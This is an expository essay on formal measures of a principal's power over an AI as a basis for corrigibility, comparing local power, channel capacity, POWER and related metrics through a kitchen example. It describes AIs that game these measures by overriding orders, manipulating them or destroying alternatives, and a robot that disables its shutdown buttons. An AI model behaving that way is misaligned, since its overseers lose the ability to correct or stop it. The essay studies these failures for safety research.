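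Cohen's remark that bringing the result about oneself sometimes matters little is hard to dispute when the result is dinner. Many people would be glad to have a kitchen that never needed instructions. The remark is much harder to accept for orders that correct the AI. These matter most when the AI has misread its principal or no longer cares what she wants, and by then her wishes have already stopped guiding the result. A person can therefore accept everything Sen says about liberty and still want an AI that its principal can stop by telling it to. A measure that protects this ability has to rank the committee where Alice's vote decides above the one where her friends read her wishes. Harms's own 2024 measure does so by giving a score of zero to servants who respond only to her wishes.

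## Measuring whether results follow a person's actions or her values

Suppose Alice wants pizza, orders pizza and gets pizza. Nobody can tell whether the kitchen followed her order or her wish, because the two agreed. To separate them, Harms's 2024 measure, local power, is based on what the kitchen would do if Alice gave the same orders but had somebody else's wishes.

### One order, two sets of wishes

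Alice's values shape what she orders at dinner, show in her body language, and determine how much she likes the food. In real life, a single set of values, v, plays all three roles. Harms adds a second set, v′, which he draws at random from a fixed distribution Q, and divides the three roles between v and v′.

| | Values behind the order | Values the kitchen can read | Values that rate the dinner |
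|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own orders | v | v′ | v |
| Baseline | v′ | v′ | v |

Local power is the average rating in the top row minus the average rating in the bottom row:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d), with a from P(A | x, v) and d from P(D | x, v′, a)] − E[v(d′), with a′ from P(A | x, v′) and d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′)].

Both averages also run over the possible draws of v′. The two terms have the same environment x (which includes the AI's policy), the same wishes that the kitchen can read, and the same ratings that score the dinner, and they differ only in whose wishes produced the order.

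Suppose for now that Alice makes no slips of the tongue, and that the draw produces a v′ that likes broccoli best. In the top row, Alice orders pizza while her face shows a wish for broccoli. Obedient servants bring pizza, which the real Alice rates at +80. The monitoring AI goes by her face and brings broccoli, which she rates at −50. In the bottom row, her order and her face both point to broccoli, so the servants and the AI both bring it, and she rates it at −50 in each case. The difference between the rows is 130 for the servants and 0 for the AI.

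If v′ likes cake best, the servants score 80 − 10 = 70, and if v′ likes pizza best, they score 0. The AI scores 0 every time. The servants average 66.7 over the three favourites, and Alice's slips lower that to 56.7.

The test is whether the world would still follow Alice's action if that action did not match her wishes. Harms calls this mismatched action a counterfactual mistake. Obedient servants would carry it out anyway. An order to stop an AI has to pass the same test, because the AI may well believe that its principal doesn't really want it to stop.

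### Harms's three kitchens

For the palace, Harms uses a Q that gives each dish a whole-number rating from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely. Each dish is then the favourite of a third of the hypothetical Alices, and they order all three equally often. If the kitchen also treats the three dishes alike, the baseline is 13.3, the plain average of Alice's ratings.

The careless servants, who get 70% of her orders right, give the real Alice pizza at 64.5% of her dinners and each of the other dishes at 17.75%. Her average is

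0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5,

so her local power is 44.5 − 13.3 = 31.2. Harms also expresses this as about 15% of the distance between the worst possible rating and the best. Perfectly obedient servants raise the average to 70 and her local power to 56.7, as one would hope, since better servants ought to make a queen more powerful.

In Harms's last example, the kitchen reads Alice's body language and always serves her favourite, whatever she orders. Her order has no effect, so P(d | x, v′, a) reduces to P(d | x, v′). Dinner depends only on v′ in both terms, so her local power over her diet is 13.3 − 13.3 = 0, although in reality she eats her favourite food every night.

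The monitoring AI differs from that kitchen only in waiting until Alice does something. Under the null-action difference, the wait earned it 66.7 points. Here it earns none. Silence is just one more action that Alice takes with a tiny probability. If the hypothetical Alices are silent as often as the real one, whatever the AI serves after silence adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out. For the same reason, obedient servants can no longer raise their score by punishing silence with broccoli, and they no longer lose points for sending up pizza when she says nothing. (The careless and obedient servants get the same scores as before only because silence happened to be worth 13.3 too.)

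The measure also ranks the voting committees as it should. Suppose Alice rates X, the option she wants, at 1 and the other option at 0, and v′ is equally likely to favour either. If Bob and Carol always disagree with each other, her vote always wins and her local power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If they read her wishes and vote accordingly, they both vote for whatever v′ favours, even when she votes for X. She then gets X half the time in both terms, so her local power is 0. It is also 0 if Bob and Carol follow a newspaper, so local power does not distinguish devoted friends from people who happen to agree with her.

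### Why the kitchen has to read the wrong wishes

The formula uses v′ in the first term to exclude any effect of Alice's wishes that bypasses her orders. A simpler measure would keep the real Alice's wishes in that term and compare her with a hypothetical Alice who wants something else. The monitoring AI would then serve the real Alice pizza, and its score would again be 80 − 13.3 = 66.7. That figure is the whole effect of her having her own wishes rather than someone else's, whether they affect the meal through her orders or in some other way.

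Statisticians do something similar in mediation analysis when they ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way. To isolate the effect through blood pressure, they hold the drug fixed and change only the blood pressure, from what it would be without the drug to what it would be with it. The resulting change in heart attacks is the natural indirect effect, and the rest of the drug's effect is direct.

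In Alice's case, her values are the treatment, her order is the mediator and her dinner is the outcome. Local power is the indirect effect of her values on her dinner through her order, averaged over many hypothetical values. With obedient servants, all 56.7 points pass through her orders, while with the monitoring AI, all 66.7 points are a direct effect of her values.

Definitions of the indirect effect differ in the level at which they hold the treatment fixed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the effect with the treatment switched on, which for Alice would mean letting the kitchen read her real wishes in both terms. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) fixes the treatment at a reference level, and Harms's formula does the same, with v′ as the reference. The monitoring AI scores 0 under either definition. With her real wishes in both terms,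 the sum is 80 − 80.

The choice matters for an AI that obeys only when it agrees. Suppose it serves what Alice orders if she names her favourite dish, and otherwise picks a dish at random. Her dinners are worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 13.3 = 73.3 on average, which is more than obedient servants give her. If the kitchen reads her real wishes in both terms, this AI scores 37.8, two thirds of what the obedient servants score. In Harms's version, her order names the favourite of v′ only a third of the time, so the first term is

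(1/3) × 70 + (2/3) × 13.3 = 32.2,

and her local power is 32.2 − 13.3 = 18.9, only a third of what she has with the servants. Harms's version seems the better one for corrigibility. An AI that carries out only the corrections it already agrees with is hardly correctable, however good its dinners are.

*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) points out that indirect effects compare outcomes from different worlds, which no real experiment can observe. For example, no patient takes the drug while having the blood pressure she would have had without it. Harms's formula requires less, because it draws Alice's order at random from the orders someone with her values would give. We then need to know only what the kitchen does when a person who wants broccoli orders pizza, which happens if she misspeaks. Harms's assumption that every action has some chance of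 happening under every set of values guarantees that such cases exist.

Staging a mismatch between a person's actions and her values would be harder. If a researcher asked a broccoli lover to order pizza, a perceptive AI might notice that she wanted her order carried out for the sake of the experiment, and obey her for that reason alone.

### Orders that somebody else has chosen

In the comments on Harms's essay, a reader asked why an AI with this goal wouldn't manipulate what Alice orders while leaving her values untouched. If pizza is the easiest dish to supply, for example, the AI could talk her into always ordering pizza and then deliver it every time.

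Harms replied that this would leave her with no power at all. The pressure is part of the environment x, and it makes Alice order pizza whatever she wants. The actions a and a′ are then the same order, the kitchen reads the same v′ in both terms, and

E[v(d), with d from P(D | x, v′, pizza)] − E[v(d′), with d′ from P(D | x, v′, pizza)] = 0.

With obedient servants, the sum for the real Alice is 80 − 80 = 0. The null-action difference would have rewarded the same manipulation with 80 − 13.3 = 66.7.

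Weaker pressure lowers Alice's local power in proportion to how often it succeeds. If the AI's persuasion works half the time, whatever Alice wants, her local power falls from 56.7 to 28.3, even though the AI is steering her towards her favourite dish and her average dinner improves from 70 to 75. An AI can raise her local power by helping her say what she means. A menu with pictures that prevented every slip would raise it to 80 − 13.3 = 66.7. The monitoring AI gained the same ten points under the old measure by overriding her slips.

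*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants. One of its conditions is that a person is disempowered to the extent that her actions, or actions taken on her behalf, are misaligned with her values. By this condition, neither Alice's forced order for pizza nor the monitoring AI's choice of dinner disempowers her, because pizza is what she wants. But both score 0 on Harms's test of local power, because the forced order would have been "pizza" even if she hated it, and the monitoring AI would have ignored any other order. Harms's test is stricter, but it is harder to apply to a record of real conversations, which shows only what each person did with the values she had.

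The reader accepted the reply for a single order and then raised a harder case. A person tells an AI to carry out a task, then wants to tell it to shut down while it is working. The AI might carry out the first order better if it stopped her from giving the second. The formula above cannot represent that conflict because it includes only one action by Alice.

### From one Alice to every possible Alice

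Local power rates every dinner by one person's tastes, so it has a fault that the earlier measures also had. The kitchen that serves broccoli whenever Alice asks for cake still scores higher than the obedient servants, 73.7 to 56.7, because the hypothetical Alices in the baseline ask for cake far more often than the real Alice does.

The opposite problem would arise if Alice didn't care what she ate. If she rated all three dishes at +10, every dinner would be worth 10 and her local power would be 0, even with perfect servants. Yet Harms's intuitive definition allows a person to have power over things she doesn't care about.

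Harms deals with both cases by averaging over the values that do the rating:

power(x) = E[localPower(x, v), with v from Q].

This score measures how much a person with values drawn from Q could expect to gain from having her own orders reach the kitchen instead of somebody else's. It is a property of the palace rather than of the particular woman who lives there. Harms wants Q fixed in advance, because otherwise an AI could raise the score by changing what Alice is likely to want.

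Suppose the servants are obedient and a person rates three dishes at random from −100 to 100. On average, her favourite gets about 50, the middle dish 0 and the least liked about −50. She orders the favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so the first term is about 42.7. The baseline averages 0 because its dishes depend on v′, which Harms draws separately from v, and no dish is better than another across all possible v. The power of whoever sits on the throne is therefore about 42.7.

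In the kitchen that refuses to serve cake, power falls by half, to 21.4. Refusing scores well when only the pizza-loving Alice does the rating, but the Alices who love cake lose heavily. An indifferent Alice also causes no trouble, because her own ratings no longer decide the result.

The table shows the three measures for the kitchens so far. Harms calculated local power for the careless and obedient servants and for servants who follow only Alice's wishes. The other figures come from applying his formulas to the same ratings and the same Q, with a random dish served after silence unless the table lists a different one.

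| Kitchen | Null-action difference | Alice's local power | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless servants | 31.2 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| Obedient servants | 56.7 | 56.7 | 42.7 |
| Obedient servants, broccoli after silence | 120 | 56.7 | 42.7 |
| Obedient servants, but someone makes her order pizza | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring AI | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AI that obeys only orders for her favourite | 60 | 18.9 | 14.2 |
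| Broccoli whenever she orders cake | 53.7 | 73.7 | 21.4 |
| Pizza every night | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the measure in the last column ranks the obedient servants highest. It also gives an AI a reason to stay responsive to orders that the real Alice will probably never give. If the kitchen stopped taking orders for cake, hardly any of her dinners would change, but her power would halve. Similarly, an AI's principal may be very unlikely to want to shut it down, but the shutdown order still counts toward the principal's power if some of the values in Q call for it.

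The measure power(x) averages over values, but only within one environment. The AI that lets a random number decide both the dish and Alice's craving therefore leaves her with a power of 0, because the number is part of x.

This does not make average power a safe goal. The ranking covers only these few kitchens, and Harms found in 2025 that an AI could exploit the subtraction in a way that none of them includes.

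### The cost of ordering, and orders nobody gives

Alice's ratings cover only her dinner, so the effort of ordering affects her score only when it changes what she does. If she had to climb three hundred steps to place an order, and still did so, her power over her diet would be the same as if she could call down from the dining room. Suppose instead that the stairs make every possible Alice give up half the time and say nothing. What the kitchen serves after silence cancels out as before, and her local power halves to 28.3.

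Widening the Domain to include the climb doesn't necessarily help. Suppose every Alice would rate the climb as a loss of 20 points. The real Alice's average drops from 70 to 50, but the baseline drops from 13.3 to −6.7, so the difference is still 56.7. Subtraction cancels any loss that is the same for every order, so such a loss doesn't affect the measure unless it deters people from giving orders, even though it makes power less worth having. A loss attached to one particular order would affect the measure, for example if only requests for broccoli required the climb.

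The measure also counts what Alice would do, which can be much less than what she could do. Suppose the kitchen has scrambled its menu, so that an order for pizza brings cake, an order for cake brings broccoli, and an order for broccoli brings pizza. Alice could have pizza every night by asking for broccoli. If she doesn't know this and orders as usual, her dinners average

0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 80 = 10.5,

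and her local power is 10.5 − 13.3 = −2.8. Once she and every hypothetical Alice know the code and use it, her local power is 56.7. The kitchen has behaved identically throughout.

Other accounts of power start from what a person is able to do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) treats the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals as the key aspect of power, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly refers to the capability to bring about any condition a person might desire. Both base their metrics on a model of human behaviour that can include what people know about the AI's actions, so a measure of ability need not assume that Alice has cracked the code. But channel capacity, the measure from information theory, does not account for her ignorance, because it depends only on what her possible actions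 would lead to.

Averaging narrows the gap between "could" and "would" in Harms's measure. An order that the real Alice would never give still counts towards average power if an Alice with different values would give it. The measure leaves out only the actions that no version of her would take, because she doesn't know about them, is afraid to take them or never thinks of them. If nobody has told Alice about an off switch in the cellar, the switch adds nothing to her power over the AI. If the AI tells her where it is, the Alices who would want the AI off can use it, and her power rises.

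## Power as the range of results a person can bring about

Harms's local power rates every dinner by somebody's values. Other measures depend only on what Alice could bring about, not on what she wants tonight. By these measures, she has power over dinner because she could have pizza, cake or broccoli, even though she would hardly ever choose broccoli.

The simplest measure of a person's power is the number of futures she can still reach. A forum post, *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read*, proposes an AI that weighs its own goal against this number. Removing its shutdown button would close off every future in which she turns it off, so the AI would lose a great deal by doing it. The post concedes that more reachable futures are not necessarily better ones, and that the AI would have no reason to help her choose among them. A commenter added that people often reduce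 their options on purpose. Someone who glues a vase in place to keep it from falling can no longer move it around the house, and an AI that cared only about the number of reachable futures might stop her.

A count also has to deal with chance. A kitchen that picks dishes at random might send up any of the three, but Alice can't choose which. Information theory offers a count that leaves out results she can't select.

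### Channel capacity

Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied it to agents in 2005 under the name "empowerment". They treated an agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later perceives as the message received. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots use empowerment to protect the people around them.

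At dinner, Alice's action is the message and the dish is what comes out at the other end. Imagine a footman who sees only the tray and tries to work out what she ordered. The mutual information between action and dish is the average amount by which seeing the tray reduces his uncertainty:

I(A; D) = Σ p(a) × P(d | x, v, a) × log₂[P(d | x, v, a) / P(d)].

The sum runs over all actions and dishes, p(a) is how often Alice takes each action, and P(d) is how often each dish then arrives. Capacity is the highest value of I(A; D) over all choices of p(a). A reliable choice among k results gives a capacity of log₂(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two results.

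With obedient servants, she conveys the most information by ordering each of the three dishes a third of the time. The footman can then tell from the dish on the tray what she ordered, so her capacity is log₂(3) = 1.58 bits. Being able to stay silent doesn't increase her capacity, because there are still only three dishes to tell apart. With careless servants, who get 70% of orders right, her capacity drops to 0.40 bits.

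Alice never has to order in these proportions. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) stress in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* that the actions in the calculation are hypothetical and the agent never carries them out. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even though it doesn't intend to jump.

The monitoring AI serves pizza after any order and a random dish after silence, so Alice can affect the dish only by choosing whether to order. If the footman sees cake or broccoli, he knows that she was silent, but if he sees pizza, he can't be sure whether she ordered. She conveys the most information by staying silent about 42% of the time, which gives her a capacity of about 0.47 bits. If the AI also serves pizza when she is silent, nothing she does affects the dish and her capacity is 0.

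Unlike the null-action difference, capacity thus ranks the obedient servants far above the monitoring AI. But it also ranks the monitoring AI, at 0.47 bits, above the careless servants, at 0.40. Those servants carry out most of Alice's orders, while the AI carries out none and only detects whether she has given one. The AI could raise its score to a full bit by serving broccoli whenever she is silent.

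We could leave silence off the list of actions, which would reduce the AI's capacity to 0 bits. But the AI could get back to 1 bit by making a different exception, such as serving broccoli when Alice orders cake, and pizza when she orders anything else. No such exception can raise capacity to 1.58 bits, because that requires Alice to have, for every dish, an action that is certain to bring it. An AI that maximized capacity therefore could not ignore her, whereas the AI with the highest null-action difference did ignore her.

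### Capacity needs an experiment

The calculation treats Alice as choosing her order freely while her wishes, and the facial expression that reveals them, stay fixed. Because her wishes never change, the monitoring AI gets no credit for reading them. Salge and Polani therefore require a model of what would happen if someone intervened and set the action, which a record of ordinary dinners can't replace.

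Suppose that a monitoring AI has served many queens, a third of whom prefer each of three dishes. Every queen orders her favourite 90% of the time and always receives her favourite, whatever she orders. Orders and dishes therefore match at 90% of the dinners, and the mutual information in the record is 1.58 − 0.57 = 1.02 bits. The orders have no effect on the dishes, and the two match because each queen's preference shaped both. Anyone who estimated capacity from the record would mistake this correlation for the influence of the orders.

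The usual calculation also underestimates the power of people who can react to what happens. Tiomkin and colleagues call it "open-loop" because it compares fixed sequences of actions, which don't change in response to events. Suppose Alice has the careless servants and can send back one dish. If she must fix her actions in advance ("order pizza, send back whatever comes, order pizza again"), she still gets pizza only 70% of the time, and her capacity stays at 0.40 bits. If she can look at the dish and send it back only when it is wrong, she gets the dish she chose 91% of the time, and the capacity of her choice among such policies is 1.06 bits.

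Tiomkin and colleagues redefine empowerment over policies that respond to events. Their version agrees with the old one in a deterministic world where an agent's actions fix everything that happens to it. The two can differ when chance or another agent, such as an AI, intervenes. The ability to react matters for correcting an AI because people usually correct a machine after seeing what it has done.

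### Robots that keep people's options open

Salge and Polani tried the idea in simple simulations. In one, a laser barrier blocks a person's way but cannot harm the robot. They calculated the person's capacity for each place where the robot might stand. It was highest where the robot's body blocked the beam and let the person through, and low right next to the person, where the robot would be in the way. Blocking the beam raised the person's capacity only when the person was close enough to walk past it. The robot had no programmed rules about lasers or the person's goal.

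A second quantity, called transfer empowerment, is the capacity from the person's actions to what the robot perceives. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a clear view of the person. Transfer empowerment was highest where the robot could see the person but was not close enough for its safety mechanism to switch it off.

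Salge and Polani acknowledge that their method requires the robot to recognise a human being and know what that person can do and perceive. The robot also needs a time horizon, and a short one favours freedom now over freedom later. They compare this trade-off with environmental law, which restricts what people may do today to prevent long-term damage.

### Servants who swap every order

A more basic problem with channel capacity is that it can be just as high when servants disobey. Suppose the servants swap every order, so that pizza brings broccoli, broccoli brings cake and cake brings pizza. Once the footman knows the code, he can still tell from the tray what was ordered, so capacity is 1.58 bits, the same as with obedient servants.

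Alice, who doesn't know the code, orders as usual and gets broccoli 90% of the time. Her dinners average −40.5, so her local power is −40.5 − 13.3 = −53.8. The scrambled menu considered earlier hurt her less, because there an order for pizza brought cake. Capacity depends on whether different actions lead to different results, not on which action leads to which result.

Salge and Polani accept this. They write that exactly how a robot's actions correspond to a person's does not matter for the calculation, as long as the robot always responds the same way. A person can learn a consistent response and then use her own movements as gestures to direct the robot. This is a fair reply in the case of dinner, because Alice would notice the swap on the first evening and work out the code within a few days, which would restore her local power.

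A person may be able to bring about a wide range of results without knowing which order produces which result. If an AI speeds up when told to stop and stops when told to speed up, its principal can still bring about either result. But if she first learns that the orders are swapped when she needs the AI to stop, it may be too late. A measure for corrigibility therefore has to include what people believe their actions will do. Local power includes this indirectly, because it depends on the orders that people with given values would actually give.

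### The best she could do for each goal

Some measures do use values, but not Alice's own. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the common philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw many possible goals from a distribution, calculate how well the agent could achieve each one if it acted perfectly, and average the results.

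A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state of the world. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with each later step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)], with R drawn from the distribution.

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a state from which nothing can change has a POWER of 1/2. A state with two lasting options has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

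"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" studies the AI's power, not the principal's. It proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, which includes staying switched on. But its definition of power works for any agent, so we can apply it to Alice.

If only dinner counts and ratings run from −100 to 100, POWER is the average rating of the best dish Alice could get. It is 0 with a single unavoidable dish, 33.3 with a choice of two, and 50 with the obedient servants' choice of three. Harms's average power for the same kitchen was lower, about 42.7, because Alice sometimes misspeaks. POWER excludes such slips because it assumes she takes the best possible action (though an appendix relaxes this). It also assumes that she knows every code, so the servants who swap orders score 50 as well.

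In Turner and colleagues' model, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on the agent's goal. A world that responds to what the agent wants therefore doesn't fit the model as it stands. We can add the monitoring AI in two ways. The definition leaves this choice open, and the monitoring AI's score depends on it.

If what the AI reads in Alice's face stays fixed at "pizza" while we vary the goal that rates the dinner, an Alice who hates pizza does best to say nothing and hope, and POWER is 19.4. If the AI instead reads each goal as we draw it, a hypothetical Alice who wants cake gets cake, one who wants broccoli gets broccoli, and POWER is 50. The AI that ignores every order then scores the same as the servants who obey every order. In this second case, averaging over goals, which seemed to make the measure independent of Alice's actual wishes, gives the monitoring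 AI credit again.

Harms's second set of values solves this problem. If one draw of values determines the dinner's rating and a separate draw determines what the AI reads, the monitoring AI's POWER is again at most 19.4. Any measure that averages over goals needs either this separation or a guarantee that goals can affect the world only through actions.

The average also depends heavily on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on one goal can give the highest POWER to a dead end, if that goal rewards the dead end. If the distribution contains only the real Alice, who loves pizza, the cook who makes pizza every night gives her a POWER of 80, the same as a perfectly obedient cook would.

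### Changing the AI instead of the dinner

Turner has also adapted channel capacity to corrigibility itself. The message in this version is the person's policy, and the message received is the policy that the AI follows at some later time n:

policy-modification corrigibility = max I(person's policy at time t; AI's policy at time n),

where the maximum is over every way of mixing the policies that the person is able to think of. It measures how many different ways she has of changing the AI.

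This score separates correction from obedience. Suppose a kitchen AI can follow any of four policies: serve what Alice orders, serve pizza every night, wait for written instructions, or shut down. If Alice can reliably install any of them, the score is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the AI obeys her dinner orders perfectly but she cannot change its policy, the score is 0, even though her capacity over dinner is 1.58 bits. The monitoring AI that serves pizza when she tells it to switch itself off also scores 0.

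Manipulation lowers the score if it leads her to install the same policy whatever she would otherwise have done. But an AI could install the opposite of each policy she asks for and still get the maximum score, as the servants who swap orders do. It could inflate the score by offering her many changes that make no difference to its behaviour. It could even kill her after receiving her instructions and then carry them out, without lowering the score. Turner thinks the score captures one part of corrigibility but is unsafe as a target for a capable AI.

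In his model, a change in the AI's policy depends on the current policies, the state of the world and what the two parties do, but not on the person's wishes. An AI that rewrites itself to suit the wishes it infers from her facial expression therefore falls outside the definition, like the monitoring AI in the original model of POWER.

### A robot that does not guess what people want

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham address several of these faults in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot estimates how likely a person would be to get each thing she might want. It isn't given information about what people actually want and doesn't try to infer it. Heitzig and Potham argue that preferences change, that behaviour doesn't identify them uniquely, and that predictions of them will always be uncertain.

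A goal in their model is a set of acceptable states, such as "pizza for dinner", which a person either reaches or doesn't. V(s, g) is the probability that she reaches goal g from state s if g is what she wants. Her power in bits is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ,

with the sum over all possible goals. If she can choose among k goals and be sure of success, W is log₂(k), as with channel capacity. The exponent ζ (zeta) makes unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, the value they recommend, a choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which together could lead to any of four results, is worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0.

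Heitzig and Potham prove that, for fully rational people and ζ = 1, W is never lower than channel capacity in a single decision if the possible goals are the possible results. But the people in their model are not fully rational. With some probability, a person acts from habit. Otherwise she leans towards actions that seem better for her goal without always picking the best. Her expectations about how other people will behave are fixed and reflect social norms. She assumes that the robot will do the worst thing for her that its commitments allow.

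Heitzig and Potham make that last assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments; they don't defend it as realistic. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person might want either. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to following the labels, a rational person presses the one for the task she wants and has 1 bit of power. If it keeps secret what the two buttons do, she can only guess, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. That is less than the 0 bits she would have if the robot did A without asking.

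W detects the swapped orders. Suppose Alice, from habit, names the dish she wants 90% of the time, whichever dish it is. With obedient servants, W is log₂(3 × 0.9²) = 1.28 bits. If the servants swap her orders without telling her, she reaches each goal only 5% of the time, and W falls to log₂(3 × 0.05²) = −7.1 bits. A kitchen that ignored her and chose at random would score −1.58. The careless servants score 0.32, and the monitoring AI scores 0 if it keeps inferring from her face that she wants pizza. W ranks these cases correctly, which channel capacity did not.

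The monitoring AI scores 0 only if it can't observe the person's goal. In Heitzig and Potham's equations, a goal affects the world only through what the person does, and the robot's policy depends on the state of the world. But somebody has to decide what counts as something the person does. If blushes and glances count, the robot can respond to them, and when Alice wants cake, she gets it because she looks at it longingly. Every goal then succeeds with certainty, and the monitoring AI scores log₂(3) = 1.58 bits. This is more than the obedient servants' 1.28 bits because the monitoring AI overrides her slips. Their measure therefore excludes the monitoring AI by assumption, since the formula has no second set of wishes that could be used to detect it.

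### Many people, over a long time

The robot serves a population, so it needs a way to weigh one person's power against another's. Write X for the sum inside the logarithm, so that a person with two sure options has X = 2. The robot's reward at any moment is

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η,

with the sum over people. Heitzig and Potham set ξ (xi) to 1, which protects a person's last choice. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have two options. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away Alice's choice and leaves her with a single option, her term becomes 1. The total is then above 1 however many options Bob receives, so no gain for him can make up for her loss. Losses by people with many options are easier to offset. The exponent η (eta), slightly above 1, discourages the robot from sacrificing power in one period for power in another.

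The robot adds up these rewards over time, counting later ones a little less, and maximises the total "softly", meaning that it usually takes the better action but sometimes takes another. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if the measure leaves out an important aspect of power.

One test of the method used a small grid world with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. The person wanted to reach a particular square on the other side, but the robot did not know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a helpful sequence of steps from the measure alone. The test gives little evidence about the monitoring AI, because the simulated person had no face to read.

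Heitzig and Potham worked out other cases on paper, and the results are mixed:

- Channel capacity never falls when a robot adds another option. Their robot stops at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six.
- If a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks her to confirm twice before it acts.
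- If two people would both do better by cooperating, the robot may lead each to expect the other to defect, because in the case they construct, each of them then cooperates.
- A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually enable only the pause button. If it considers itself useful enough, it may disable both.

The last two cases conflict with Soares and colleagues' requirements that a corrigible AI not deceive people and that it tolerate their attempts to turn it off. In the button example, the person has the equivalent of 100 sure options while the robot is running, and the robot expects her to press each button 1% of the time. It disables both buttons only if she would have about one option left without it. But it never enables the destroy button at these odds, because destroying the robot would permanently end its help to her. Even if the robot expects her to press that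 button only 0.1% of the time, it enables the button only if she would keep at least 92 of her options without the robot.

The robot is protecting her power as the formula measures it. The formula counts being able to destroy the robot as one more goal among a hundred and gives no special weight to the ability to correct the AI that is doing the measuring. Heitzig and Potham say they are cautiously confident in the approach, and they call for independent attempts to break it and for tests with real people. These checks matter even more if developers want to train assistants on such a measure.

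### Five kitchens

The comparison below uses the original channel capacity, counts silence as one of Alice's possible actions, and holds her wishes fixed. If she says nothing, the kitchen chooses at random unless the row lists something else. Capacity and local power agree on the AI that always serves pizza and on the punishment for silence. They differ on the monitoring AI that waits for her to act, where capacity includes her choice between ordering and saying nothing, and most of all on the swapped orders.

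| Kitchen | Null-action difference | Alice's local power | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient servants | 56.7 | 56.7 | 1.58 |
| Monitoring AI that waits until she does something | 66.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Monitoring AI that also serves pizza after silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedient servants, broccoli after silence | 120 | 56.7 | 1.58 |
| Servants who swap every order | −53.8 | −53.8 | 1.58 |

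## What an AI does when it maximises a difference

The obedient servants scored highest on Harms's average power among a short list of kitchens. An AI maximising that measure would instead search all the policies open to it, including ones nobody considered when writing the formula. Average power is one average minus another, and the AI's policy affects both. The null-action difference had the same structure, which is why an AI could raise it by punishing silence. Harms replaced silence with an order from somebody with other values, so his measure is a safe goal only if an AI cannot raise its score by making the result of that order worse.

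### The doubt Harms recorded in 2024

Harms noticed a possible problem when he published the measure in June 2024. He considered an AI so capable that it could work out Alice's whole set of values from her order and then bring about the best possible result for them. In that case,

power ≈ E[v(best result for v) − v(best result for v′)],

with v and v′ drawn separately from Q. The first term is how a person rates a world arranged to suit her. The baseline is how she rates a world arranged to suit somebody else. An AI can raise the difference by making people hate the worlds it arranges for others. Harms called this somewhat worrying, said he was unsure how much it mattered, and left it for later.

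A simplified palace shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that Q contains three equally likely Alices, who love pizza, cake and broccoli respectively. Each rates her favourite at 100, the other two dishes at 0 and a ruined dinner at −100. None of them makes slips of the tongue. (Harms gave no figures for any of this, so the scores below are new calculations from his formulas.) Obedient servants always bring the favourite of whoever is ordering, and the baseline is the average rating of somebody else's order:

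100 − (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 66.7.

Now let the kitchen obey every order and also destroy whatever the other two dishes are made from. If Alice orders pizza, she gets pizza while the bakery and the vegetable garden burn. An Alice who loves pizza still rates the evening at 100, but suppose that the other two would rate it at −100. The score becomes

100 − (100 − 100 − 100) / 3 = 133.3.

The kitchen has doubled its score without disobeying anyone. Alice does not mind tonight, but she may want cake next week, and Harms's single-step model leaves that possibility out. Anyone else in the palace who prefers cake is much worse off, and the formula counts their loss as a gain in Alice's power.

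### Ruin when the order matches the wish

Harms reported a more serious flaw on 19 November 2025. The opening essay of his series, *0. CAST*, now includes a note that the attempted formalism "failed catastrophically".

To find the flaw, he simplified the formula in two ways. He assumed that an order fully reveals the values behind it, and that the AI can bring about any result it chooses. The AI's policy is then a function f with two inputs. One is the set of values it can read from Alice directly, and the other is the set of values her order reveals. Average power becomes

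power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

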